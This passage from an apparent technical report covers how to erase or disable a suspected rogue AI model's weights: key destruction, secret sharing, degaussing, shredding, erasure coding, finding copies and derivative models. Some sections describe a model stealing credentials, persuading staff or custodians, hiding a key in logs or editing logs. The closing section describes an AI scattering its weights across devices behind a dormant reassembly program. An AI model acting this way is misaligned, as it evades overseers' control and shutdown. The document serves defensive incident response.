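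Both services stop using the key as soon as the customer schedules its deletion, so the delay does less harm than its length might imply. But anyone with the right permissions can cancel the deletion during the wait, including a model that has stolen an administrator's password, so responders should restrict those permissions first. AWS customers can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait, which could expose a forgotten job that is still trying to load the weights.

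Disabling a wrapping key does not stop a server from using a data key it has already unwrapped. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted volume attached to a running server. The server's hardware keeps the data key and continues to read and write to the volume. Access fails only when someone detaches the volume and tries to attach it again. Even then, weights in working memory stay there, so responders still have to shut the servers down.

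Deleting a key does not always destroy every copy. AWS offers customers dedicated hardware for storing keys, but it does not remove deleted keys from the hardware's backups. If the original key is in a store outside AWS, deleting the AWS entry does not affect it. The customer has to find and destroy these remaining copies.

### When someone has already read the key

NIST (2012) compares a key to the combination of a safe. If an adversary knows the combination, even the strongest safe gives no protection. A suspected model might have read the key through an administrator's account or persuaded an employee to send it. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so it would be easy to hide in a log file or an outgoing message.

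Destroying the official copy of a leaked key does not help much, because anyone with another copy can still decrypt any ciphertext they can reach. Responders then have to sanitise the ciphertext as well, which leaves the key with nothing to decrypt but brings back the problem of finding every copy of the ciphertext.

The model could also have obtained a data key without seeing the wrapping key. Many key servers never release a wrapping key and only unwrap data keys on request. One successful request would have been enough, and deleting the wrapping key afterwards would not disable that data key. The key server's logs should show which accounts made requests, provided the model could not alter the logs.

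Destroying the key does not affect any copy of the decrypted weights. Every server that runs the model holds the decrypted weights in memory, so there may have been many opportunities to copy them. But the weights are much harder to move than a key. Sending 2 TB over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours, although a compressed version would take less. Network monitoring has a fair chance of catching a transfer of that size, but almost no chance of catching a 64-character key. Finding no sign of a large transfer is therefore some reason to believe that the weights did not leave, but not that the key didn't.

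### Rekeying

A developer can keep the model but shut out everyone who had access by rekeying it. Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* recommends this when a customer suspects that someone has used a key without permission. The customer decrypts the data with the old key, encrypts it with a new one, and only then disables the old key or schedules its destruction, because destroying the old key first would erase the data.

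Rekeying controls access to the weights but does not erase them, because anyone with the new key can still run the model. OpenAI used it to control access to checkpoints after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The developer can rekey in seconds by wrapping the same data key with a new wrapping key and leaving the data unchanged, but this does not protect against someone who has copied the data key. Full rekeying requires reading all the data and rewriting it under a new data key. For the forty checkpoints in the earlier example, this would take about 22 hours if 28 disks copied to 28 others at once. The old ciphertext may also remain on backups and in invalid flash pages, where a leaked copy of the old key would still decrypt it.

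### Splitting the key among custodians

A developer can also divide the key so that no single person can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five custodians each hold a share, and any three of them can rebuild the key. Two custodians who combine their shares learn nothing about it.

The method works because three points determine a parabola, while many parabolas pass through any two. Software picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the key and gives each custodian one other point on it.

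Suppose the key is 11 and the software picks the polynomial 11 + 3x + 5x². In this small example, we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 17, so the key and every share are between 0 and 16.

| Custodian (x) | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

The first three custodians rebuild the key by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second, and adding the third, which gives 6 − 9 + 14 = 11. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. If only the first two custodians meet, they can work out only that the key is the third share minus 3. The third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could be too. A real scheme works the same way with numbers large enough to hold a 256-bit key.

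Once the developer has split the key and destroyed the original, the weights are still on the drives, but no single person can decrypt them. They are in effect erased until three custodians agree to restore them. The developer can make the erasure permanent by destroying any three of the five shares, because the remaining two are not enough to reconstruct the key.

Splitting the key also protects against mistakes. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of being tricked into giving up a share. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the five give way is about 0.9%. If each custodian instead has a 10% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing the model by accident is also about 0.9%. But the chances may not be independent. Custodians who work for the same manager, or who hear the same persuasive argument from a model, may well all give way together. Custodians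 from different organisations who store their shares offline are a better safeguard.

Outsiders asked to trust the arrangement need evidence that there is no other way to get the weights. The developer should generate and split the key on a clean, isolated computer, in front of witnesses, and then destroy the unsplit key. The custodians don't control access to the weights if the developer kept a copy of that key or if an unencrypted checkpoint remains on another server.

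The custodians should also rehearse with a test key, because Shamir's basic method does not detect a false share. If the third custodian in the example gave 15 instead of 14, the calculation would produce 12 with no sign of an error. The weights would fail to decrypt, but the custodians would not know whose share was wrong. Later versions of the method let them check each share.

Finally, when three custodians agree, the whole key exists again on the computer that combines their shares, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. The developer should therefore open the weights only on an isolated machine. Afterwards, the developer has to re-encrypt them with a new key and split that key among the custodians. Otherwise, someone who copied the old key could open the weights without the custodians.

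## Degaussing, shredding and other physical destruction

Responders who don't trust a drive's firmware or the secrecy of its encryption key can still destroy the drive. Physical destruction doesn't need a working interface, so it can also be used on drives that have failed. But each method works on only some kinds of storage, and a drive can look wrecked while nearly all of its data remain.

### How a degausser works

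A hard disk's platters are coated with tiny magnetic grains. On a modern disk, each grain's magnetisation points either up or down, and each bit occupies a small cluster of grains. The head reads data by detecting the boundaries where the direction changes. A degausser exposes the whole disk to a magnetic field strong enough to realign the grains' magnetisation, which removes those boundaries. Some degaussers use permanent magnets. Others discharge a bank of capacitors through a coil, which produces a very strong field for a fraction of a second.

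The field needed to degauss a drive depends on the coercivity of its magnetic material, which is measured in oersteds. A glossary from the NSA (2015) defines coercivity as the field that brings a fully magnetised material back to zero magnetisation. At that point only about half the grains have turned, so a degausser that just matched the coercivity would leave many grains unchanged and some of the recorded pattern intact. The field needs to be well above the coercivity for this reason, and also because the drive's metal parts partly shield the platters from a short pulse.

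One degausser on the NSA's approved list produces a field of 20,000 gauss and can erase disks with a coercivity of up to 5,000 oersteds and tapes of up to 2,800, according to its maker's figures in Recycling Today. One gauss corresponds to one oersted in air, so the field is four times the highest disk coercivity the machine is rated for. By comparison, a fridge magnet produces around 100 gauss.

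Degaussers can also lose strength. A hard knock or a temperature above 48.9 °C irreversibly weakens permanent magnets, and pulse degaussers degrade gradually with use. Looking at a disk doesn't reveal whether the degausser was too weak. The NSA tells users to test degaussers before each session.

Degaussing is especially convenient for backup tapes. Overwriting an 18 TB tape at 400 MB a second takes 12.5 hours and needs a tape drive, while a degausser treats the whole cartridge in one short cycle. However, the operator has to know the type of tape. In the talk *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, the standard's editor, Hatfield (2022), points out that some cartridges have no label and that newer media can need a stronger degausser than the organisation owns.

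### Why a degaussed disk stops working

A hard disk finds its tracks by reading position marks that the factory wrote on the platters. Degaussing normally erases these marks along with the data, and the drive cannot write new ones. Without them the head cannot find a track, so the disk can no longer read or write. The degausser's magnetic field can also damage the magnets in the motor and the head mechanism. Some tapes carry similar marks and also become unusable.

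Responders can check an overwritten disk by reading it back, but they can't check a degaussed disk this way. A drive that no longer works is poor evidence of erasure because, as Hatfield warns, a degausser can damage the mechanism without erasing the data. Someone could then move the platters to a working drive and read them. Better evidence would be a recent test of the degausser's field, a record of each disk's model and coercivity, and a witness who saw the disks go through the degausser.

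### Why flash is unaffected

A flash cell stores data as electrons trapped behind a thin layer of insulation. A steady magnetic field acts only on moving charges and cannot give the trapped electrons the energy to escape. A changing field creates an electric field, but a pulse that rises to 20,000 gauss in a thousandth of a second would induce only about 50 volts per metre at the edge of a drive. To erase a cell, a flash drive applies something like a billion volts per metre across the insulation.

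A solid-state drive that someone degausses by mistake therefore keeps its data, and may still work. The NSA warns that some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance, and tells staff to check the manufacturer and model number. The flash memory in hybrid disks also survives degaussing. For these disks, the NSA lets staff remove the external circuit board, degauss the disk, and destroy the board as they would a flash drive.

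### Heat-assisted disks

To fit more data on a platter, manufacturers make the grains smaller. Ordinary warmth can flip very small grains at random, so the coating needs a higher coercivity to hold its data for years. Eventually the coercivity becomes so high that no disk head can produce a field strong enough to write.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this with a laser in the head that heats a spot on the platter for about a nanosecond. The heat lowers the spot's coercivity enough for the head to write, and the coercivity rises again as the spot cools.

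A degausser has to erase the disk at room temperature, without the laser. The coating is usually an iron-platinum alloy, whose coercivity can exceed 20,000 oersteds. That is at least four times the rating of the machine described above, and more than the field it produces. Degaussing such a disk could ruin the mechanism but leave the data in place.

The NSA's Policy Manual 9-12, of 19 February 2026, has a separate table for these disks, which requires incineration above 670 °C unless the agency's product lists specify another method. The April edition of its list of machines for destroying hard disks (NSA, 2026) gives only incineration for them. The 670 °C minimum is well above the roughly 480 °C at which iron–platinum loses its magnetisation.

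Any hard disk made after 2020 may be of this type. Disks of this type sold in the United States must carry a statement about laser safety standards on the label, and those sold in the European Union must carry the words "Class 1 consumer laser product". The largest disks use this technique and are attractive for storing old checkpoints, so a developer may well own some without having thought about how to destroy them.

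Few data centres have a suitable incinerator, so the disks would have to leave the site with their data intact unless somebody erased them first. Overwriting works as well on a heat-assisted disk as on any other, because the laser heats the platter on every write. Responders should therefore overwrite the disks before sending them to an incinerator.

### The NSA's rules for each kind of storage

The manual and the product lists together give these options:

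| Storage | Methods the NSA accepts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss, then deform the platters; disintegrate to 2 mm; or incinerate above 670 °C |
| Hybrid disk | Treat the disk and circuit board separately; disintegrate everything to 2 mm; or incinerate above 670 °C |
| Heat-assisted disk | Incinerate above 670 °C |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss; disintegrate to 2 mm; or incinerate above 650 °C |
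| Flash drive | Disintegrate to 2 mm; or incinerate above 500 °C |
| Ordinary working memory | Cut all power for at least an hour; disintegrate; or incinerate above 500 °C |

Disintegration grinds a device into particles, which for hard disks and flash drives must be no more than 2 mm along their longest edge. For working memory, the recommendation is an hour without power. Measurements of how quickly the data fades suggest that a few minutes is enough, but the extra wait is little trouble once the server is off. The NSA also advises holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment, to drain the capacitors.

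Buyers have fewer options than the table suggests. The NSA's April list includes 20 deformers still in production but no disintegrator for hard disks. An organisation that buys only listed machines would therefore have to degauss and deform its ordinary disks, or burn them.

These rules bind the NSA's staff and contractors, and an AI developer would normally follow them by choice. They cover routine disposal, while emergency sanitisation is covered by a separate NSA instruction on classified material. A developer that follows the manual during an incident is therefore using a procedure written for people with plenty of time.

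The NSA has staff remove labels and markings before they destroy a device, which makes sense when a label might reveal a secret. Removing them could cause trouble in an investigation, so a developer that needs to prove which drives it destroyed should record the serial numbers first.

### Why crushing alone is not enough

A deformer bends, punches or corrugates a disk's platters. To get on the NSA's list, a machine must deform every platter in a drive within 30 seconds. The NSA stresses that a deformer alone does not sanitise a hard disk, which must be degaussed first.

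Bending a platter leaves most of its grains magnetised as they were. The damage stops the platter from spinning under a head, which would prevent most people from reading the data, but a laboratory that can examine the surface directly doesn't need the platter to spin.

Advertising could easily mislead buyers. Verity Systems' *The NSA Evaluated Products List* (2024) promotes a crusher, the Crunch 250, that breaks a hard disk into small pieces within 9 seconds and supposedly makes recovery "physically impossible". The NSA does list the machine, but as a deformer. A certificate stating that an NSA-listed machine crushed a drive therefore doesn't prove that the drive was sanitised.

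Hatfield describes shredding and pulverising as obsolete under the IEEE 2883 standard, because storage is now so dense that the particles can hold significant amounts of information. The standard accepts melting and incineration, and degaussing with special precautions. The NSA is less strict and still accepts 2 mm particles for everything in the table except heat-assisted disks.

The standard also has an environmental purpose. Hatfield reports that organisations destroy tens of millions of drives a year, and argues that this wastes reusable parts and rare materials. According to BitRaser, a companion guide from 2025 reserves destruction for storage that is broken or obsolete, or for owners with a very low tolerance for risk. BitRaser has a commercial interest in that advice. A developer with a suspected rogue AI could reasonably claim the exception for low risk tolerance. The argument about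 density doesn't depend on the environmental one, and anyone can check it with some arithmetic.

### How much data a fragment holds

On a disk that stores 1 terabit (a trillion bits) per square inch (about 645 mm²), one side of a 2 mm by 2 mm piece of platter holds 4/645 of a terabit, or about 6.2 billion bits. That is about 0.78 GB, enough for about 390 million 16-bit weights. Platters normally carry data on both sides, which doubles the amount.

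This density is about right for the 20 TB disks in the earlier examples. With ten platters, a 20 TB disk stores 1 TB on each surface, over a recording area of roughly 8.8 square inches, which works out at 0.9 terabits per square inch. The densest disks store more. Hatfield gives 2 terabits per square inch for 2020, up from 0.012 in 1998 (the slide gives the 2020 figure in terabytes, presumably a slip for terabits). That seems high for a disk on sale in 2020, but a 40 TB disk with ten platters would come close.

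Flash is denser still, at around 20 gigabits per square millimetre in recent chips, so a piece of one chip 2 mm square holds about 10 GB. Manufacturers also stack chips inside a package, often 16 deep, and a piece of that size would hold about 160 GB if the stack stayed together.

| A piece measuring 2 mm by 2 mm | Data | 16-bit weights | Pieces needed for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platter, 1 terabit per square inch, one side | 0.78 GB | 390 million | 2,600 |
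| The same platter, both sides | 1.6 GB | 780 million | 1,300 |
| Platter, 2 terabits per square inch, both sides | 3.1 GB | 1.6 billion | 650 |
| One flash chip | 10 GB | 5 billion | 200 |
| Stack of 16 flash chips | 160 GB | 80 billion | 13 |

The first of these pieces could in principle hold a small language model such as BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters. The same piece would hold only 0.04% of the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which is far from a working model.

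The piece would also hold many separate runs of weights rather than one continuous stretch. A disk writes a file along circular tracks, and cutting through the platter severs them. If the disk packs 2 million bits into each inch of track and 500,000 tracks into each inch of radius, the piece contains about 39,000 short arcs, each with around 10,000 weights. Neighbouring arcs come from places a megabyte or more apart in the file, and somebody would have to work out where each one belongs.

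A 256-bit encryption key occupies only about three thousandths of a millimetre of track, so nearly any fragment could contain one intact. Drives that held unencrypted keys therefore warrant stricter treatment than drives that held only weights, because one recovered key could decrypt a complete copy stored elsewhere.

### What it would take to read one

Hatfield lists laboratory techniques including fitting a new circuit board to a disk, reading a bare platter on a test rig called a spin stand, electron microscopy and X-ray probing. A new circuit board helps only if the disk's mechanism still works, and a spin stand needs a platter that can spin. Reading a 2 mm fragment would require scanning its surface with a microscope.

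At 1 terabit per square inch, a bit is about 13 nanometres long and 51 wide, which is close to the finest detail that a magnetic force microscope can resolve. If the microscope could read the bits and took ten minutes to scan a 10-by-10-micrometre square, one side of the fragment would need 40,000 scans, or about nine months of continuous work. Reading a 2 TB model would take nearly 2,000 years with one microscope, or about two years with a thousand.

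The speeds in this estimate are guesses, and better equipment could greatly reduce the total. But anyone trying to recover the data would also have to find the right fragments among the debris, decode the raw signal without the drive's electronics, and put millions of arcs in order. The NSA tells staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and to mix the remains, which makes the search harder. Grinding the disks to 2 mm is therefore enough to keep a large model from running, but someone could still recover a short document.

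Many shredders cut much larger pieces. A one-inch square of platter holds 125 GB on each side at the density above. A coarse shredder is worse for flash, because a chip package of around 12 mm by 18 mm could pass through intact. A package of 16 one-terabit chips holds 2 TB, the size of the whole trillion-parameter model, although a drive would usually spread the file over several packages. Wei and colleagues showed that chips removed from a drive can be read with cheap equipment. Anyone who shreds flash drives in a machine built for hard disks should therefore check the pieces for intact chips.

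### The disk from the space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. An experiment on board, which studied how xenon gas flows in near-weightlessness, stored its results on an ordinary commercial hard disk. The experiment's team had received about 85% of the data during the flight but needed the full set. They assumed the disk had burned up.

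Engineers later found the hard drive among the debris of the space shuttle Columbia. The disk was cracked and singed, and the team sent it to Ontrack, a data recovery company in Minneapolis, according to Scientific American's *Hard Drive Recovered from Columbia Shuttle Solves Physics Problem*. Ontrack's engineers cleaned the platters and put them in a newly built drive, according to the company's *How Data Survived The Space Shuttle Columbia Disaster*. In two days they recovered 99% of the experiment's 340 MB of data. *Space Shuttle Columbia Hard Drive*, the announcement of a NASA talk by Pederson (2008), gives the same figure.

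The circumstances favoured recovery. Ontrack credits the experiment's old operating system, DOS, which did not scatter data around the disk. The disk could hold less than 400 MB, so each bit took up much more space than on a current disk, and a scratch or speck of dirt would destroy far more data on a 20 TB disk. Modern storage systems also spread large files over many drives, so one salvaged disk would probably contain only part of a model.

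Even so, the platters survived an accident that destroyed a spacecraft. They were intact enough to spin again and had not become hot enough to lose their magnetisation. The same could be true of disks from a burned-out server room or disks attacked with a hammer. Hatfield's list of things that do not count as sanitisation includes scratching the platters with a screwdriver and shooting the drive with a shotgun, with a note that people really do both.

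### How long a data centre would take

A degausser or crusher usually takes one drive at a time, so physical destruction is fast for a few drives but slow for many. Overwriting can run on every drive at once.

The estimates below use the NSA's 30-second limit for deformers. They also assume one minute to load and run a degausser, and three minutes for a technician to remove a drive and record its serial number. The figures for physical destruction assume one machine or one technician at each step, working without a break.

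| Step | 28 disks | 10,000 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and record | 1.4 hours | 21 days |
| Degauss | 28 minutes | 7 days |
| Deform | 14 minutes | 3.5 days |
| For comparison: overwrite all disks at once | 22 hours | 22 hours |

The 28 disks hold the forty checkpoints in the earlier example. Two people could destroy them in an afternoon, well before an overwrite finished. Overwriting becomes faster than destruction with a single degausser at about 1,300 disks, and is much faster at 10,000. At the 9 seconds per drive that Verity Systems advertises, deforming 10,000 disks would take 25 hours, but that speed would barely shorten the whole job because removing and degaussing the disks takes much longer.

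Having 20 technicians on duty at all times, five degaussers and three deformers would cut the time needed to destroy 10,000 disks to about a day and a half. Few organisations keep five degaussers ready, and constant use would wear the machines, so operators would need to keep testing them. Where the drives can still be trusted to follow commands, it is quicker to destroy the keys or start an overwrite on every disk, then physically destroy only the drives that fail or that responders have reason to distrust.

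### Electromagnetic pulse

A much more drastic proposal is to disable a rogue AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, assesses this as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. The pulse can damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. A wire one centimetre long would experience about 500 volts at the pulse's peak of 50,000 volts per metre.

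The pulse would not erase a hard disk. At that electric field strength, its magnetic field is only about 1.7 gauss, a few times the Earth's own, while the degausser described above produces 20,000 gauss. The pulse's electric field is also about 20,000 times weaker than the one that erases a flash cell. It could destroy the electronics around the cells, but the data might still be readable from the chips, just as someone could move a disk's platters to a working drive.

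Even the damage to electronics is uncertain. Vermeer notes that a windowless metal building would reduce the field tenfold, and that data centres may be especially well shielded. Covering the contiguous United States with a pulse at more than 75% of its peak strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. The pulse could also cripple the power grid and the computers people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might still return from backups.

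## What must be gone before the model cannot run again

Shredding one drive rarely destroys a large model, because storage systems spread big files over many drives and keep enough redundant data to recover the files after several drives are lost. A responder has to work out how much of the weights must be erased, then look for anything else that could be used to restore or recreate the model, including copies elsewhere, models trained from it and the data that produced it.

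### A file in fourteen pieces

Many large storage systems use erasure coding, which adds calculated spare pieces to a file so that it survives drive failures. ("Erasure" in this name means accidental loss.) Suppose a system splits a 2 TB weights file into ten data pieces of 200 GB each and calculates four parity pieces of the same size from them. It stores the 14 pieces on 14 drives, using 2.8 TB in total. The system can rebuild the file exactly from any ten pieces.

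The method works like a set of simultaneous equations. The ten data pieces are the unknowns, and each surviving piece supplies one equation. Solving for all ten unknowns takes ten equations, so to prevent exact recovery a responder must destroy at least five of the fourteen pieces, leaving at most nine.

However, each data piece is a plain copy of part of the file, and anyone can read it without the others. If the responder happens to destroy the four parity pieces and one data piece, the nine surviving data pieces still hold 90% of the weights. The outcome depends on which five go:

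| Data pieces destroyed | Parity pieces destroyed | Weights still readable | Chance, if the five are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 80% | 9% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 42% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 13% |

On average, about 64% of the weights stay readable. A tenth piece, perhaps on a faulty drive that a technician swapped out last month, could restore the whole file.

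These systems also repair themselves. When a drive disappears, the software recalculates its piece from the others and writes it to a spare drive. If a responder pulls out drives one at a time, the system may replace each piece. It is safer to shut the storage system down before sanitising all 14 drives. If the developer encrypted the weights before storing them, destroying every copy of the key makes all the pieces unreadable at once.

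How useful the surviving 90% would be depends partly on how the file is split across the drives. A very large language model has perhaps 100 layers, stacked in order. If each drive holds one continuous stretch of the file, losing a drive removes about ten neighbouring layers. More often, the system cuts the file into small strips and writes them to each drive in turn, so losing a drive removes a tenth of every layer.

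The missing part may also survive elsewhere, such as in the 32-bit master weights of a full checkpoint. A checkpoint from a few hours earlier in training has slightly different values, but they are probably close enough to fill a gap.

### Models with missing layers

Each layer adds a correction to a running result, so software can skip a layer and still produce an answer. Engineers remove layers to make models smaller and faster, and their experiments are some of the best evidence of what a partly destroyed model could do.

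In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 trimmed versions of four models, then tried their method on a fifth model with 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. The fifth model kept 92% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice tests after losing 16 layers, and 82% after losing 24.

Those percentages overstate how much ability the trimmed versions kept, because guessing alone would score about 35% on these tests. The full model scored 72.8%, and the trimmed versions scored 66.8% and 59.8%, so they kept 84% and 66% of its advantage over guessing.

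Su and colleagues also had two advantages that someone salvaging a damaged file would lack. They chose which layers to remove and patched each gap with a simple calculation fitted to the intact model's internal values.

Their results without patching are closer to what would happen if a drive were lost. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing the eight consecutive layers whose loss did the least harm raised perplexity from 13.7 to about 45. Removing 12 consecutive layers chosen the same way raised it to about 244.

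Losing a drive is unlikely to remove the run of layers that the model can best do without. In all four of the smaller models, Su and colleagues found some pairs of layers, usually near the start, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) shows that the damage varies widely with which layers are removed, as three random choices of layers to remove from a Mistral model gave perplexities ranging from 8.7 to 134.7.

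None of this measures the abilities that worry a responder most. A multiple-choice question requires one good answer, while breaking into a computer system may require a hundred correct steps in a row. If damage cut a model's success rate at each step from 99% to 95%, its chance of completing 100 steps would fall from 37% to 0.6%. A damaged model would therefore probably lose its ability to do long tasks well before it stopped answering questions, but this is reassuring only if nobody repairs the model.

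### Models with a few wrong numbers

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons (units that each compute one value inside the model) whose loss would cause a collapse. In several models, switching off three neurons was enough.

The collapse was sudden. When asked for the capital of France, one 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron switched off, 46% with two off, and 0.0005% with three off.

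Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied single weights with a similar effect. Setting the known "super weights" of one 7-billion-parameter model to zero raised its perplexity from under 10 to about 42,000, but its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 60.5%. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be a poor way to find them.

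A model can survive damage that isn't aimed at its weak points, such as damage from a failing drive. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), reversing the signs of two carefully chosen weights cut a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78% to zero, but after 27 random reversals in its early layers it still scored 70%.

The same applies to lost pieces of the file. If a missing piece held a random tenth of the neurons, it would have a one in a thousand chance of including all three critical ones. The chance is higher if the critical neurons sit close together in the file, and Qin and colleagues found that they tend to cluster in the outer layers.

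Losing a tenth of every layer does much more damage than reversing 27 signs, and these experiments do not test it. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that engineers can remove 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining. But engineers remove the smallest weights, while losing a drive removes weights of all sizes.

A responder could disable a model quickly by zeroing its critical weights, but that would not sanitise anything. Anyone with another copy could restore the values. Even without a copy, if only one 16-bit weight had been zeroed, someone who knew which one could try all 65,536 possible values in about 18 hours at one test a second.

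### Repair by further training

Someone with most of a model and enough computing power could also train what remains to work around the damage. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), researchers removed layers from models and then trained the remaining layers on practice questions for each test. Models that had lost 25% of their layers could still perform well, but some that had lost 50% scored close to random guessing even after this training. Because the training targeted one test at a time, these results are limited evidence of whether a model would regain its general abilities.

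In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) repaired models that had lost layers during training. Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of processors, so when a whole group fails, its layers are lost. The researchers replaced the missing layers with a weighted average of the layers on either side and continued training, which made the replacements do a similar job to the originals. On models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, this was up to 12% faster than having each processor duplicate its neighbour's work in case of failure.

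The method's limits help the responder. The first and last layers each have only one neighbour, and they do more specialised work. Blagoev and colleagues could rebuild them only by changing the training run in advance so that the neighbouring layers learned to replace them, and an ordinary model has not been trained this way.

No experiment shows what percentage of a trillion-parameter model must be destroyed to stop it from running again. Evidence from smaller models suggests that a model missing a tenth of its layers may still work and one missing a quarter may be repairable, while one missing half would need so much retraining that reusing the rest would save little over training a new model. A responder who has destroyed just enough pieces to prevent exact recovery should therefore destroy more.

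### Where the copies are

Repair matters only if no complete copy is left, and usually there are several. Most of them exist for good reasons:

| Place | Why a copy is there | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Several groups of processors train the same model on different data | Job scheduler |
| Snapshots | The storage system preserves earlier versions of files | Snapshot list |
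| Backups and tapes | The developer needs to recover from a fire or an attack | Backup catalogue |
| Inference servers (which run the model for users) | Each group of servers loads the full weights | Deployment records |
| Staff machines and project folders | Researchers test or modify a checkpoint | File-access logs |
| Partners | Cloud companies and outside testers run the model | Contracts and transfer logs |
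| Other cloud regions | The developer wants fast service or protection from an outage | Replication settings |

Deleting the original often leaves these copies in place. Snapshots are designed to let people recover deleted files. Nobody can delete write-once backups, a common defence against ransomware, through software until a set period ends. Deleting data in one cloud region may not delete the copies in another.

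A company is unlikely to discover a forgotten copy from its storage bills. A typical list price for cloud storage is 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, so a 2 TB copy costs $46 a month, too little to stand out in the accounts of a company that spends billions on computing.

### Building an inventory

Responders can use hashes to search for copies. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes, whatever their names. Responders calculate the hash of each known weights file, scan every drive they can reach, and list the matches. At 2 GB a second, reading the 560 TB of checkpoints in the earlier example would take about 78 hours on one server, or less than three hours on 28.

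Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so a hash search will miss a copy that someone compressed, encrypted, converted to another format or split into different files. It will also miss a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 2 TB model shrinks to 0.5 TB and usually still works well. To find altered copies, responders can look for any unexplained file above a certain size, then compare samples of its numbers with the original weights.

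Access logs provide a second way to find copies. The team starts where the training run first saved the weights and lists every account that read them. Each of those accounts may have made a copy that other accounts then read, so the team repeats the check for every copy it finds until there are no more to trace. This can find altered copies and copies on machines that have since gone offline. It fails if the logs have expired or if the model could edit them.

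When two searches work independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many copies both missed. Suppose the hash scan finds 40 copies and the logs lead to 30, of which the scan also found 24, or 80%. If the scan found 80% of all copies, there are 50 in total. The two searches together found 46, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard to find by either method, as a deliberately hidden one would be.

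Some copying leaves no trace in file logs. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that security researchers have paid little attention to weights in the memory of graphics processors. It warns that other customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, or someone tapping the physical connections, could read the weights without disturbing the service.

Even a careful developer can overlook something. OpenAI found one checkpoint late in its response to the Hugging Face intrusion. A sensible inventory therefore includes a date and lists which places were and weren't searched, and the team reopens it when something new turns up.

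### Models trained from the suspect

A complete inventory of copies still leaves out derivative models. A fine-tuned model is the original with some extra training, so it contains nearly everything in the original, slightly altered. Erasing the original does not affect the fine-tuned model.

Developers often fine-tune a model with an adapter, a small file of adjustments that they apply to the original weights. The adapters that Subramanian and colleagues trained for one model contained 0.16% as many numbers as the model. An adapter cannot run alone, but if the unwanted behaviour came from it, anyone with the file could reproduce that behaviour by applying it to another copy of the same base model.

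A distilled model learns to imitate the original's outputs, so it need not contain any of the original's weights, but it may still pick up the original's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, although nothing in the lists referred to them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

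That experiment shows that reading the training examples is not enough to rule out a distilled model inheriting a tendency to disobey its operators. The trait transmitted was a harmless preference, under laboratory conditions, so the experiment does not show that a distilled model will inherit such a tendency. Developers need a record of which models came from which, so that they can restrict the relatives of a suspected model and test each one. A company that erased all of them without testing could lose most of its products.

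The search should also cover checkpoints from earlier in training. If the behaviour began halfway through training, every later checkpoint probably has it, so a developer who returns to the second-to-last checkpoint may restore the problem.

### Stolen and public copies

A developer can erase only the copies it controls. If someone has stolen the weights, erasing the original leaves the stolen copy intact and can make it harder to recognise. Investigators who kept only hashes could identify an exact copy, but to identify a quantised or fine-tuned one they would need at least a sample of the original weights.

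Weights that a developer has published are even harder to erase. The developer can ask hosting sites to remove them, and the sites can use hashes to block exact re-uploads. But anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it, share it privately or upload an altered version. Removal may slow new downloads, which helps if the danger comes from casual misuse, but it will not stop a determined user.

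### Dormant copies

The model itself might also have made a copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses catastrophic incidents in which an AI system works against attempts to control it. It divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation, the counterpart of eradication. If responders lift containment before they have neutralised the threat, the threat is uncontained again.

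Neutralisation is difficult because the system may have prepared for it. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI divides its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that people are relaxing their precautions, the program reassembles the model and gives it a prompt the AI wrote before containment.

Gruetzemacher presents this as a hypothetical case and acknowledges its difficulties. The AI would need login details for many devices, which would take long-term planning and strong skills in hacking or persuasion. Running a model across them could also be extremely slow.

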